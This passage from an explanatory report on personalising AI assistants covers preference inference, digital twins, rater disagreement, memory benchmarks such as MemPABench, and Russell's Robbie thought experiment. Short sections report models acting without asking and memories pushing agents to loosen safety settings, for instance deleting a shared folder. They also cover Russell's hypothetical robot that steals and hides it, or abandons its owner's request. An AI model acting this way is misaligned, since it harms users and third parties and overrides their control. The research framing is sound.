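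The 30% and 3% figures come from assuming that people's plans show what they want better than their late-night actions do. That is plausible, but people sometimes have good reason to drop their plans. Ben might lock the app after one bad morning, then be glad to unlock it on election night.

Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys. If Ben says he wanted to read about two articles and the app recorded six, Feed B is the better explanation. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a few answers can show how to interpret the clicks. Whether Ben opens the app at all is also evidence, because in the model his reflective side makes that decision.

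People's statements about themselves can also be wrong. The participant who asked for .com addresses, for example, then accepted one ending in .edu. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Ben may say he wants to read less because it sounds responsible. Still, a survey answer and a late-night click are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them is better evidence than more of either. When they disagree, the assistant at least has something to ask about.

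The language model inside the assistant is a third source of assumptions. It was trained on text in which people explain, excuse and regret what they do, so it should rate "he couldn't stop reading" as far more likely than "he hates the news and always does what he wants least." This helps a lot in ruling out the absurd explanations, but less in choosing between the two sensible ones, because people themselves disagree about those. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a model's guess about Ben will reflect some mixture of such views.

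### Language models that predict particular people

Researchers have tested how much language models can learn about one person by building digital twins, which are models that predict a person's new answers from their past ones. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from interviews and surveys. They divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin correctly predicts 68% of all their answers, the twin scores 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

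*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins given both interviews and surveys scored 0.86 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Those given only interviews scored 0.83, and a model given only people's demographic details scored 0.74, so demographics accounted for much of the twins' score. The twins did worst on economic games, scoring 0.66, though these games are closer to real choices than attitude questions are.

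Later work has reached similar scores on different questions. Twin-2K-500, a dataset published by Toubia and colleagues in 2025, contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from it predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 88% of the retest benchmark. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects examined. That is a serious weakness for an assistant that has to separate wants from errors, because it needs to know how people's choices go wrong.

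Twins may also serve unusual people badly. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people rated their own quantitative and intuitive skills and those of their organisations. The twins' average ratings were close to the real ones, but their individual ratings varied less from person to person, possibly because the language model pulled everyone's towards its own average. Ana's twin might therefore make her look more like other users than she is.

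The people in these studies also answered long interviews or hundreds of questions, which few users would do for an assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that no published work had yet built twins from the mixed records that companies already hold, such as loyalty-scheme data. An assistant's store of emails, appointments and old chats is at least as messy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* adds that predicting held-out answers doesn't establish how far twins can replace new answers from people. By the same reasoning, a high score at predicting Ben's answers wouldn't show that an assistant can stop asking him questions.

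Even a perfect score would not show whether people want what they choose, because they can repeat the same mistake when retested. A perfect twin of Ben would read the news until two, and the assistant would still not know whether to find him more articles or lock the app. This matters when people often regret what they choose. It hardly matters for much of an assistant's work, because if Ben would choose the shorter of two drafts, the shorter one probably suits him.

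A more useful test would have the twin predict both what Ben will do at one in the morning and what he will say about it a few days later, when he is rested and knows how the next day went. If the predictions differ, the assistant has good reason to ask him, early in the evening, whether he wants the app locked. His later judgement could still be wrong, since people can easily undervalue a pleasure once it is over. But unlike a correct prediction that he will read, it would be evidence about whether the reading was good for him.

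## How much users differ, and in what

Ben can choose something at one in the morning and judge that choice differently a few days later. So two people who choose differently don't necessarily have different preferences. A separate model for each user needs data, is hard to test and puts privacy at risk, so it is worthwhile only if users differ in lasting ways that affect how an assistant should treat them.

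### Why people disagree about a reply

Suppose a hundred people compare two replies to the same request, and 60 choose one while 40 choose the other. Four causes could produce that split:

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | Ana wants to see drafts and Ben doesn't | A per-user model or a written rule |
| Differences between contexts | Ben wants to see a draft to his largest client, but not one to a colleague | Giving the model the context |
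| An ambiguous request | "Make it shorter" could mean cutting a sentence or half the page | A question |
| Noise | Ana is in a hurry and taps the wrong draft | More judgements |

An assistant needs a per-user model only to capture stable differences between people. If everyone wants more care with important clients, a shared model can learn that from pooled feedback.

Reward-model training often treats disagreement as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most of them to other causes, such as underspecified requests and differences over response style. These causes can also combine, because people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026). If Ana always takes "make it shorter" to mean half the page and Ben always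 takes it to mean one sentence, they will seem to have different tastes, even though they might agree if they knew what the writer meant.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated judgements can separate these causes. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. (A switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so not every mismatch was a reversal.)

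Suppose a person picks the reply they really prefer with probability p. Ignoring ties, two of their answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when p is 0.8, so a person who contradicts themselves almost a third of the time may still be choosing their favourite four times out of five.

Someone who picks their favourite of two replies 80% of the time will, if asked twice, give the same answer in 68% of cases. Two people with the same favourite, each picking it 80% of the time, will match just as often. But if 70% of people favour one reply and 30% the other, two people chosen at random will match only 53% of the time. The gap between 68% and 53% is evidence that people's preferences really differ. If the two figures were equal, people would probably differ only through noise.

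A developer can test for context by repeating the comparison with the same person in a new situation. If the match rate drops from 68% to 59%, about a quarter of people have changed favourites. The developer can test for ambiguity by adding the missing detail to the request and checking whether two people agree more often.

The repeat should also swap the order of the replies, in case someone just picks whichever comes first. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with people rating how similar two replies were, and added identical pairs to check that they were paying attention. On a five-point scale, their repeat ratings moved by a third of a point or less on average. Preferences may be less steady than these similarity ratings.

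### Rankings from 115 Chatbot Arena users

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used votes from a 2023 dataset with 20 models and 13,383 users. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, then measured how closely each user's ranking matched the overall one, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

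Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 using Elo ratings, a method from chess, and 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users. The researchers conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the crowd's, and that a single leaderboard is misleading for most of them.

The votes are too sparse to show this. Users asked 59 different questions each on average, so they cast roughly 59 votes. Each vote involves two models, which gives about six results per model. Even if all users had the same preferences, a ranking built from six results per model would be partly luck. Its expected correlation with the true ranking is roughly

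√( V / (V + 0.25/n) )

where n is the number of results per model and V is the variance of the models' true win rates. Suppose those win rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so that V is 0.0144. Users with identical preferences would then have these correlations:

| Votes cast | Results per model | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (the minimum) | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 59 (about the average) | 5.9 | 0.50 |
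| 380 (about the maximum) | 38 | 0.83 |

On these assumptions, the observed 0.43 is about what identical users would produce. If the models were further apart, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected figure for identical users at 59 votes would be 0.70, and 0.43 would suggest real differences. The study's 95% confidence interval for the Elo average, 0.39 to 0.48, doesn't resolve this, because it accounts for which users happened to be in the sample but not for how few votes each of them cast.

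A better check, which the main analysis doesn't include, would split each user's votes in half and see how well the two rankings agree. With the 12-point spread, a user with 59 votes and perfectly stable preferences would score only about 0.15. A developer could then judge the correlation with the crowd against that low ceiling.

Both methods used the same votes, so users' tastes can't explain why one gave 0.43 and the other 0.04. The methods treat small numbers of votes differently. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote. A model that wins its only contest, against an equally rated model, gains 16 points, while one that wins nine out of ten ends up about 100 points ahead. Bradley-Terry estimates the strengths that make the votes most probable. A single win is most probable if the winner is infinitely strong, so a model with one win and no losses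 can rank above the one that won nine out of ten. According to the paper, Elo also uses ties, while Bradley-Terry uses only wins and losses.

Each user's Elo ratings start out equal and use only that user's votes. Smoothing therefore can't pull them towards the overall ranking, although Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths away individual preferences and has this effect. The 0.43 has to come from agreement in the votes themselves. The 0.04 probably comes mostly from unstable estimates, but it is so low that the software's handling of models with only wins or only losses may also have contributed.

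Users also asked about different things. One asked mainly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. If one model is better at history and another at programming, people with the same taste in answers will rank them differently depending on what they ask about. Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict their rankings, with 35% less error than the average ranking for Elo and 12% less for Bradley-Terry. But they tested this on only 18 users, and they used the results from the same 18 users to choose the designs of their prediction networks.

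### Country, topic and person

Larger datasets include more people, but they do not always let researchers separate the causes of disagreement. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024 and Li and colleagues used to test P-RLHF, concentrates on subjects where values differ. Its median participant made 19 comparisons. Only one person judged the replies to each prompt, so there is no direct way to tell whether two participants disagreed because of their tastes or because they had asked different questions.

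In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that PRISM's replies were also too alike for models to learn much from their labels. When they relabelled the replies as if raters consistently favoured one side of a broad division in values, such as traditional over secular, models trained on these labels hardly moved towards that side. When they instead had a single model write four deliberately different replies to each prompt, the trained models beat the original ones in about 70–90% of comparisons. So if raters see only similar replies, a developer may underestimate how much they disagree.

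The same researchers surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four replies. One was a language model's default. The other three took opposite sides on a question of values or struck a balance. Most of the prompts concerned one of two dimensions:

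- traditional or secular values
- survival values, which stress economic and physical security, or self-expression.

These dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about matters such as religion, abortion and national pride, but they didn't explain differences between countries here. The spread of preferences looked much the same in all five countries, and people within each country chose very differently. Zhang, Milli and colleagues think this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, an assistant learns little from Ana's nationality about how she wants help with a speech, though it might learn more if she asked about abortion.

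Their main analysis leaves out every choice of the default reply, which was very popular:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random choice among four options would give 25%, so there was considerable agreement on the default, though it varied by country. That agreement also qualifies the study's finding that the English replies of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of people, because those values came from the choices people made when they passed over the default.

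The survey is weaker evidence of stable differences between individuals. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if they divided evenly. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have made fewer than three other choices on each dimension. If everyone had picked at random among the non-default replies, scores based on three choices would still have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores would centre on "balanced", with some people towards every corner, which is roughly the pattern the researchers report. Real differences could also produce this pattern, but distinguishing them from chance would take more choices from each person.

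Community Alignment, the dataset that the same researchers later built, is better suited to this. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore compare different people on the same replies, and check whether someone who disagrees with the majority on one prompt also disagrees on others.

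The survey compares countries, so it doesn't show how much of the differences between people age, education or religion would explain. In the work on digital twins, demographic details alone accounted for much of the score on social attitudes. But that score includes answers a model could guess because most people give them, so group membership explains less than it appears to.

### The same concerns, different directions

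Ana and Ben differ mainly in how much they want an assistant to do without asking, which none of these datasets was designed to measure. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied proactive assistants, which offer help before being asked. They sorted preferences into five dimensions: when to interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much control the user keeps, how the assistant phrases things, and how it adapts to the situation.

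Thirty-four people saw illustrated scenes from daily life, each with two possible responses from an assistant, one from the researchers' personalised system and one from an unpersonalised system. Each person judged ten pairs, and overall they found the personalised response more appropriate in 62% of comparisons.

That figure is weak evidence of the value of personalisation, because the system had adapted to simulated personas and had no information about the participants. If people liked responses tailored to somebody else, the most likely reason is that those responses were better by standards most of them shared. The researchers' simulations are consistent with this explanation. Training on patterns common to many simulated users raised the share of correct decisions about when to intervene from 14% to 82%, and adapting to each user raised it only to about 88%.

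The participants' explanations are more informative about how people differ. Participants rejected suggestions that came too early, too late or during the wrong activity, even when the content was reasonable. Many preferred an assistant that asked before acting. They tended to mention the same dimensions but differed in what they wanted. For example, some wanted more detail and others wanted less. Xuan and colleagues conclude that a developer can learn from many users which dimensions matter, but has to learn each user's preferences on those dimensions from that user.

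In a second study, the same people went through ten more scenes with an assistant that never changed, one that adapted to their feedback, or one that adapted only every other time. Those with the adaptive assistant reported more trust, comfort and satisfaction on average than those whose assistant never changed. They mentioned fewer interruptions during focused work, shorter messages after they had asked for brevity, and more caution when they wanted control. Each group had only about eleven people, and Xuan and colleagues treat both studies' results as descriptive. Of the 34 participants, 29 were under 35, so a broader sample might have differed more.

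### Where users agree

Users seem to agree most on whether a reply serves its purpose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives an idea of how far they share standards. Its model learned from some participants which features made a reply better, then predicted the choices of other participants. It predicted 72.8% of their strong preferences correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more popular type of reply. People tended to prefer longer replies with more headings. They liked personal details that were relevant to the question, and disliked unwarranted assumptions about themselves.

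The participants repeated their strong preferences only 74% of the time, so no model could have predicted every choice. Even a model given everyone's true preferences would have been right in roughly 74% to 85% of cases, depending on how evenly that inconsistency was spread. Tailoring predictions to each person could therefore have raised the shared model's accuracy by at most about 12 points. This estimate is rough because it relies on 46 repeated judgements, but it suggests that most of what was predictable about these choices was common to many people.

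People differ more in how much detail they want, how much they want an assistant to do unasked, and which values they want a reply to express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would find it out of place. Both groups could agree that the reply should be kind, but the assistant couldn't tell from that whether to draw on faith.

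If users differ mainly in where they stand on a few common dimensions, an assistant could capture most of the differences between them with a few weights for each user, or by asking a few well-chosen questions, instead of learning each person's preferences from scratch. But this result comes partly from how the studies were designed. In Xuan and colleagues' first study, the paired responses differed on dimensions that the researchers had already chosen, so participants had good reason to mention those. The written explanations that accompany 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment could show whether people also care about things that researchers haven't thought to vary.

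## How well today's assistants remember and apply preferences

Even if an assistant can learn most of what it needs about Ana from a few remarks, it has to keep those remarks and use them at the right moment. Suppose Ana objects in March when her assistant sends an email without showing it to her, and in June she forwards a colleague's message with the words "deal with it". Unless the developer has retrained the language model, it retains nothing from March and can act on her objection only if other software has stored the objection as text and adds that text to the model's input.

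### How a remark reaches a later decision

Memory systems differ in their details, but most go through four steps:

1. Writing. The system stores something from each conversation. Some systems store the raw messages, some use a language model to extract short statements such as "Ana has physiotherapy on Thursdays", and some keep a running summary in a file.
2. Retrieval. When a new request arrives, the system looks for stored memories that resemble it.
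3. Placement. The system puts the best matches into the prompt along with the request. If it keeps a short summary file, it can skip the search and insert the whole file.
4. Revision. The system changes its records when new information conflicts with them. According to Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QUMem*, a popular system called Mem0 can add, update, delete or keep an entry, while another, Zep, tracks whether each fact is still valid.

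Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which here are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, explain, the system computes an embedding q for the request and an embedding m for each memory, then ranks the memories by

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Real embeddings contain many numbers, but suppose they had only two, one for how much a text is about meetings and one for how much it is about approval. The request to deal with the colleague's message might be (0.9, 0.1). A record of a meeting the assistant moved in April might be (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.99 to the request. Ana's objection, "run it past me first", might be (0.2, 1), which has a similarity of 0.30. If the system retrieves the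 ten closest memories and Ana has moved ten meetings since March, her objection will not be among them.

### Feedback before and after acting

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, published by Meta, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) describe a system called PAHF that repeats three steps. The assistant asks the user a question if the request is ambiguous, acts on preferences retrieved from memory, and updates its memory if the user corrects the result. They tested it on online shopping and on tasks in which a robot handles objects. The assistant had to learn each user's preferences from scratch, and those preferences changed partway through the test.

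PAHF had a higher success rate than a version that only asked beforehand in all four comparisons that *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* reports (70.5% against 54.1%, 68.8% against 35.7%, 41.3% against 34.4%, and 70.3% against 56.0%). A version that only took corrections afterwards adapted to changed preferences about as quickly as PAHF, but it made more mistakes overall.

Asking beforehand doesn't catch a change in preferences, because the assistant is still too confident in the old preference to ask. Suppose it is 95% sure that Ben wants meetings moved without being asked. Under Horvitz's rule, with the numbers used earlier, it acts without asking when it is more than 90% sure. If Ben changes his mind after a moved meeting annoys a client, the assistant will still be 95% sure, and it will learn of the change only when he complains.

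### Four users and 99 sessions

Shopping tasks mainly test whether an assistant remembers what a user likes, but *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it remembers how the user likes to be helped. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. The researchers changed the names and places so that a model couldn't work out a user's preferences by recognising the character.

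Each user has 14 interaction preferences, with one setting for work and one for personal life. They cover matters such as tone, length, how much reasoning to show and whether to send reminders unprompted. One of them, the level of autonomy, is almost exactly what Ana and Ben disagree about. It has three settings:

- reactive, where the assistant asks before it drafts anything, changes a record or contacts anyone
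- self-directed, where it drafts and makes routine changes by itself but asks before anything goes to another person
- autonomous, where it does all of this by itself and reports afterwards.

Ana's setting for email would be self-directed and Ben's would be autonomous.

Each simulated user went through 99 sessions covering four months. In 94 of them, the assistant carried out tasks with tools such as email, calendars and travel, and the user reacted to how it behaved. In one of these, the assistant texted somebody without checking, and the user replied that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first." In the other five sessions, something went wrong and the user changed a preference. One user, for example, stopped wanting the assistant to handle several errands at once after a cheap flight went unbooked.

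Afterwards, the assistant faced 28 new tasks for each user, one for every preference in each context. It could draw on earlier conversations only through its memory, and it had to declare which setting it was choosing. The researchers tested four models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) with four memory systems. They also ran each model with no memory, and again with the correct setting written into the prompt. The averages, in per cent, were:

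| Memory | Chose the right setting | Right in both contexts, where the two differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Retrieval of raw messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 (retrieval of extracted statements) | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS (another retrieval system) | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| Summary file | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

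Choosing at random would have been right 45.2% of the time, so after 94 sessions of feedback, the three retrieval systems were no better than having no memory. The summary file added 9.6 percentage points (95% interval: 3.9 to 15.6).

About half of that average gain came from one user. The file raised accuracy by about 20 points for User A, but by 5 to 10 for each of the other three. The interval accounts for the sampling of preferences but not of users, so the gain for a different kind of user could easily fall outside it.

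The more capable models didn't do better. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest score of the three models with a published result on a general index of intelligence, yet it chose the right setting least often on average across the memory systems (49.8%, against 56.0% for Qwen3.8-27B). Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but even a more capable model can't apply a preference that the memory system doesn't pass to it.

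### Objections that stay in storage

Li and colleagues checked a sample of the prompts given to the models for preferences that applied to the decision. Only 7 of 334 prompts contained one when the assistant used any of the three retrieval systems, compared with 60 of 111 when it used the summary file. Retrieval mostly returned what had happened in earlier sessions, such as which tasks the assistant had done and for whom.

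In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four memory systems had stored the objection. When a similar occasion arose, the system that searched raw messages returned the old reminder but not the objection, while Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. With each of these three systems, GPT-5.6-Sol chose to contact the user again. With the fourth system, a summary file that contained the objection, it stayed silent, as the user wanted.

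This is the problem in the two-number example. A request describes a task, so a search based on it finds similar tasks, but an earlier objection to how the assistant behaved may share hardly any words with the request.

An assistant could search for what it needs to know about the user instead of searching for the request itself. QUMem, a system built by Wang and colleagues, first lists what the assistant needs to know, then turns that list into searches and works out what the results imply about the user now. For Ana, the first step might produce "Does she approve emails before they go out?", which is much closer to her objection than "deal with it" is. QUMem also separates statements that arrive together. If a programmer says they prefer concise code and that the current project has to run on Python 3.9, the preference may apply to future projects, while the Python requirement applies only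 to this one. Wang and colleagues have tested QUMem on other benchmarks but not on MemPABench.

Models don't always follow a preference even when it is in the prompt. If a model followed every applicable preference in the summary file and otherwise did as well as with no memory, it would choose correctly about 77% of the time (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.496). The actual figure was 59.2%. The sample is small and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models often overlooked or misread preferences in the file. They almost never did when the prompt contained only the relevant setting and its definition, so a long file of mixed notes is probably harder to use.

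### Home rules at work

The summary file helped models follow changes in a user's preferences, but it made them more likely to apply a preference in the wrong context. In a personal session, one user asked for one task at a time, and the file recorded this under a general heading. At work the same user wanted all topics handled together, but the file recorded this correction as a narrow exception for closely related items. Three of the four models then chose one task at a time at work in every run.

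The four users had 18 preferences whose settings differed between work and personal life. Models applied one context's setting to the other in 26.9% of cases with the file and 6.0% without memory, an increase too large to be chance. They got both contexts right less often with the file, 14.4% of the time compared with 21.8%, but this change is less certain because its 95% interval runs from a 17-point fall to a 1-point rise.

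A system that retrieves too little misses Ana's objection, while one that always shows the model everything may lead it to apply the objection where she didn't intend it. Recording the context each preference came from would help. "Ana wants to approve emails to colleagues" is a safer record than "Ana wants to approve emails", although the assistant must still work out whether she wants to approve an email to her sister.

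When models chose the wrong setting in these tests of context and change, they usually chose their default, the setting they pick with no memory. These defaults vary between models. Without any information about the user, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the self-directed setting for autonomy all 36 times, whereas Qwen3.8-27B chose the autonomous one 24 times out of 36. Ana would therefore be safer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash if her assistant forgot her objection, while Ben would be happier with Qwen3.8-27B.

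### Right choice, wrong behaviour

A model can declare the right setting and then behave differently. Li and colleagues had a language model judge each reply and action against the user's preference on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted 4 or more as a pass. When the prompt supplied the correct setting and the model chose it, most settings passed in 95% of cases. Five of them passed in only 60%:

| Setting | Passed |
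|---|---|
| Hide the reasoning | 38% |
| Keep replies short | 50% |
| Ask for missing facts one at a time | 61% |
| Ask for all missing facts together | 74% |
| Recommend one option only | 77% |

When the settings called for brevity, models kept writing too much. In one run with the summary file, a model chose short replies, planned "one compact block", and then wrote six numbered steps with an introduction and a closing tip. When the settings dealt with missing facts, models guessed when they should have asked. One user wanted a calendar entry for dropping off prints but hadn't decided when to arrive. The model chose to ask for missing facts one at a time, but then filled in the arrival time without asking.

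These habits probably come from training. A pooled reward model that scores thorough answers higher trains the assistant to write them for everyone, and a contrary instruction in the prompt has to overcome that training in every reply.

Ana's rule about email is easier to enforce because it doesn't have to depend on how the model tends to behave. In MemPABench, a separate program held back outgoing messages whenever the assistant had chosen the self-directed setting, and released them once the user agreed. Li and colleagues added this program because current agent software lacks many such controls. The program can't help if the assistant chooses the wrong setting, but a user who could choose the setting directly wouldn't depend on the assistant's memory.

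### What users like

Memory works better for content preferences, which concern what the user wants in an answer or recommendation. Li and colleagues point to PERMA, a 2026 benchmark on which assistants with Mem0, MemOS or plain retrieval correctly answered most questions about such preferences. The same kinds of system gave no benefit on MemPABench. If Ana asks for a restaurant, both her request and the relevant memories are about food.

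PersonaMem, another benchmark of this kind, uses histories of up to a million tokens. The best results from Wang and colleagues came from QUMem with Gemini-3.5-flash, which answered about 74% of questions correctly with histories of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. Mem0 with the same model scored about 67% on those and 59% at a million tokens. With a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, QUMem's scores varied widely with the kind of question:

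| Kind of question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Why a preference changed | 89% |
| Facts the user had shared | 80% |
| The user's latest preference | 64% |
| New ideas that would suit the user | 36% |

Today's assistants are fairly good at recalling what users have told them, but worse at working out what would suit a user in a new situation.

Some content preferences are also hard to infer even when the model has the user's whole history in its prompt. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 756 histories written with the help of a language model. In one, a researcher wants a paper to stress classical methods when writing with Dr Chen, who once disagreed with the researcher about this, and computational methods when writing with Dr Park. The researcher reveals these preferences only through feedback on earlier drafts. The model is then given a new request and has to state what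 the researcher will want.

The researchers split each preference into separate expectations, about three on average. Precision is the share of the model's listed expectations that were correct, and recall is the share of the user's expectations that the model found. If a user has three expectations and the model lists four, two of them correct, precision is 50% and recall is 67%. None of the ten models tested scored above 50% on precision or 65% on recall. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since overtaken these three, so current scores may well be higher. But the results show that a model can store every word of a conversation and still fail to recognise which parts apply.

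### When a preference spoils the answer

A preference can also interfere with parts of the task it shouldn't affect. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual multiple-choice questions with and without a relevant preference, such as one for concise answers. With the preference, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the best models tested, each missed 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without it, and Mistral-7B missed 26%.

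This measure counts only the losses. The researchers also report how many questions a model answered correctly in only one of the two conditions. For the better models, these made up more than 8% of all the questions they got right in either condition. A model that loses 5 of 100 correct answers must gain more than 3 new ones to exceed 8%, so the net loss for the best models was less than 2 in 100. Some of the changes could also be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers could have measured by repeating the test without the preference. The losses for small models are too large to dismiss this easily.

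A preference for brevity can lead a model to cut reasoning steps it needs to answer a question. Okite and colleagues suggest answering without the preference first, then rewriting the answer in a second stage to suit the user. With this method, the share of replies that were wrong or ignored the preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama-3-70B, and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral-8x7B. Ana's assistant could check the sums in her budget report first, then shorten the explanation. The method wouldn't work for a preference about when to act, because rewriting a reply can't undo an action such as sending an email.

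When Okite and colleagues mixed irrelevant preferences in with a relevant one, most models followed the relevant preference much less reliably, though they made about as many factual errors as before.

When an assistant can use tools, an irrelevant memory can change its actions. Zhang and colleagues tested cases in which a user's everyday traits, such as impatience or a liking for minimal effort, affected safety settings in unrelated work. The failure rate averaged 5.1% without memory and over 50% with it. Ben's wish not to be asked about meetings could similarly lead his assistant to delete a shared folder without asking. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often memories from one part of a user's life leaked into another, as when a medical detail turns up in a work email. This happened in 27.0% of tests on OpenClaw, a personal agent, running on GPT-4o-mini.

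The tests were designed to find these failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The researchers reduced the failures by training a small network, MemGate, to sit between the memory store and the language model and weaken the parts of a memory that don't suit the request. Leakage fell to 3.5%, and the agent's score on a general test of long-term memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter probably didn't work just by suppressing memory. But it can only filter what the search has found, so it wouldn't recover Ana's missing objection.

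### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, explain that privacy and consent make it hard to collect and release real conversations, and that real feedback is often ambiguous or inconsistent. Researchers know a simulated user's preference exactly and can test every memory system on the same four months. That makes simulations good for comparing systems and for finding where a preference gets lost.

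Tests with simulated users are much less informative about how often an assistant will fail a real person. The simulated users in MemPABench always accepted or objected to the assistant's behaviour when it involved the preference being tested. Two people who read 112 of the sessions found that the user's reactions revealed the preference in 99.3% of them. Ben often says nothing, so his assistant would have less to learn from. Simulated feedback can also rely on a doubtful interpretation of silence. When Ma and colleagues generate training data, they count a conversation that ends without a follow-up as a success, although a real user may have given up.

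In another respect, MemPABench is harder than real life. Its rules stop users from stating a preference outright, whereas Ana can write hers into her custom instructions. Her instructions would then resemble the condition in which models chose correctly 99% of the time, except that her rule would appear among others. The users are television characters chosen for being distinctive, and the researchers set 25 of the users' 112 preferences themselves because the scripts didn't establish them. The benchmark didn't test the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

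Data from real users mostly concern what assistants store. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 80 people donated their ChatGPT records, which European law entitles them to obtain. ChatGPT had made 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them. Users had asked for 84 of these entries (4.1%), and 25 people had asked for at least one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users had requested a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 entries, and contrasted this with OpenAI's statement to users that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

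The contrast is partly unfair, since users can also control what ChatGPT remembers by correcting or deleting entries afterwards. But the figures show that users seldom tell it what to remember, so ChatGPT itself selects most of what it keeps. The figures don't measure whether it later applied those entries correctly. The first study also predates the version of memory that OpenAI announced in June 2026.

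A few studies have asked people directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, one of these, warns that preferences learned from many people may not match what one user expects, and that predicting someone will like a personalised reply isn't the same as having their consent to store the information. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) draws on interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of whom described times when a companion had remembered, forgotten or unexpectedly mentioned something about them. People may want a companion and an email assistant to remember different things.

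The companies that run these assistants could measure the problem without simulated users by counting how often real users have to repeat a correction. If Ana objects to an unapproved email in March and to another in June, her assistant has failed to remember or apply what she said. The count would miss people who stop complaining, so it would understate the problem.

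## When the user's wishes affect other people

An assistant that applies everything Ana has told it could still cause trouble for her colleagues. Suppose she likes meetings late in the day, so it moves Thursday's to four o'clock, when a colleague who is due to attend collects his son from school. The assistant can't work out how much his preferences should count by learning more about Ana's.

### Russell's dilemma

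In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates two bad answers with a robot, Robbie, and its owner, Harriet. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*.

In one version, Robbie serves only Harriet. If she doesn't care about other people, it might steal from online bank accounts for her. Russell argues that holding her liable would only teach Robbie to hide what it did. Even if somebody could prevent crimes, it would jump queues and find countless other legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principles or because they aren't clever enough to find them.

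In the other version, which Russell tells in Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Robbie cares about everyone equally. Harriet comes home hungry after working through lunch and asks for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would make one, and people in Somalia would gain nothing.

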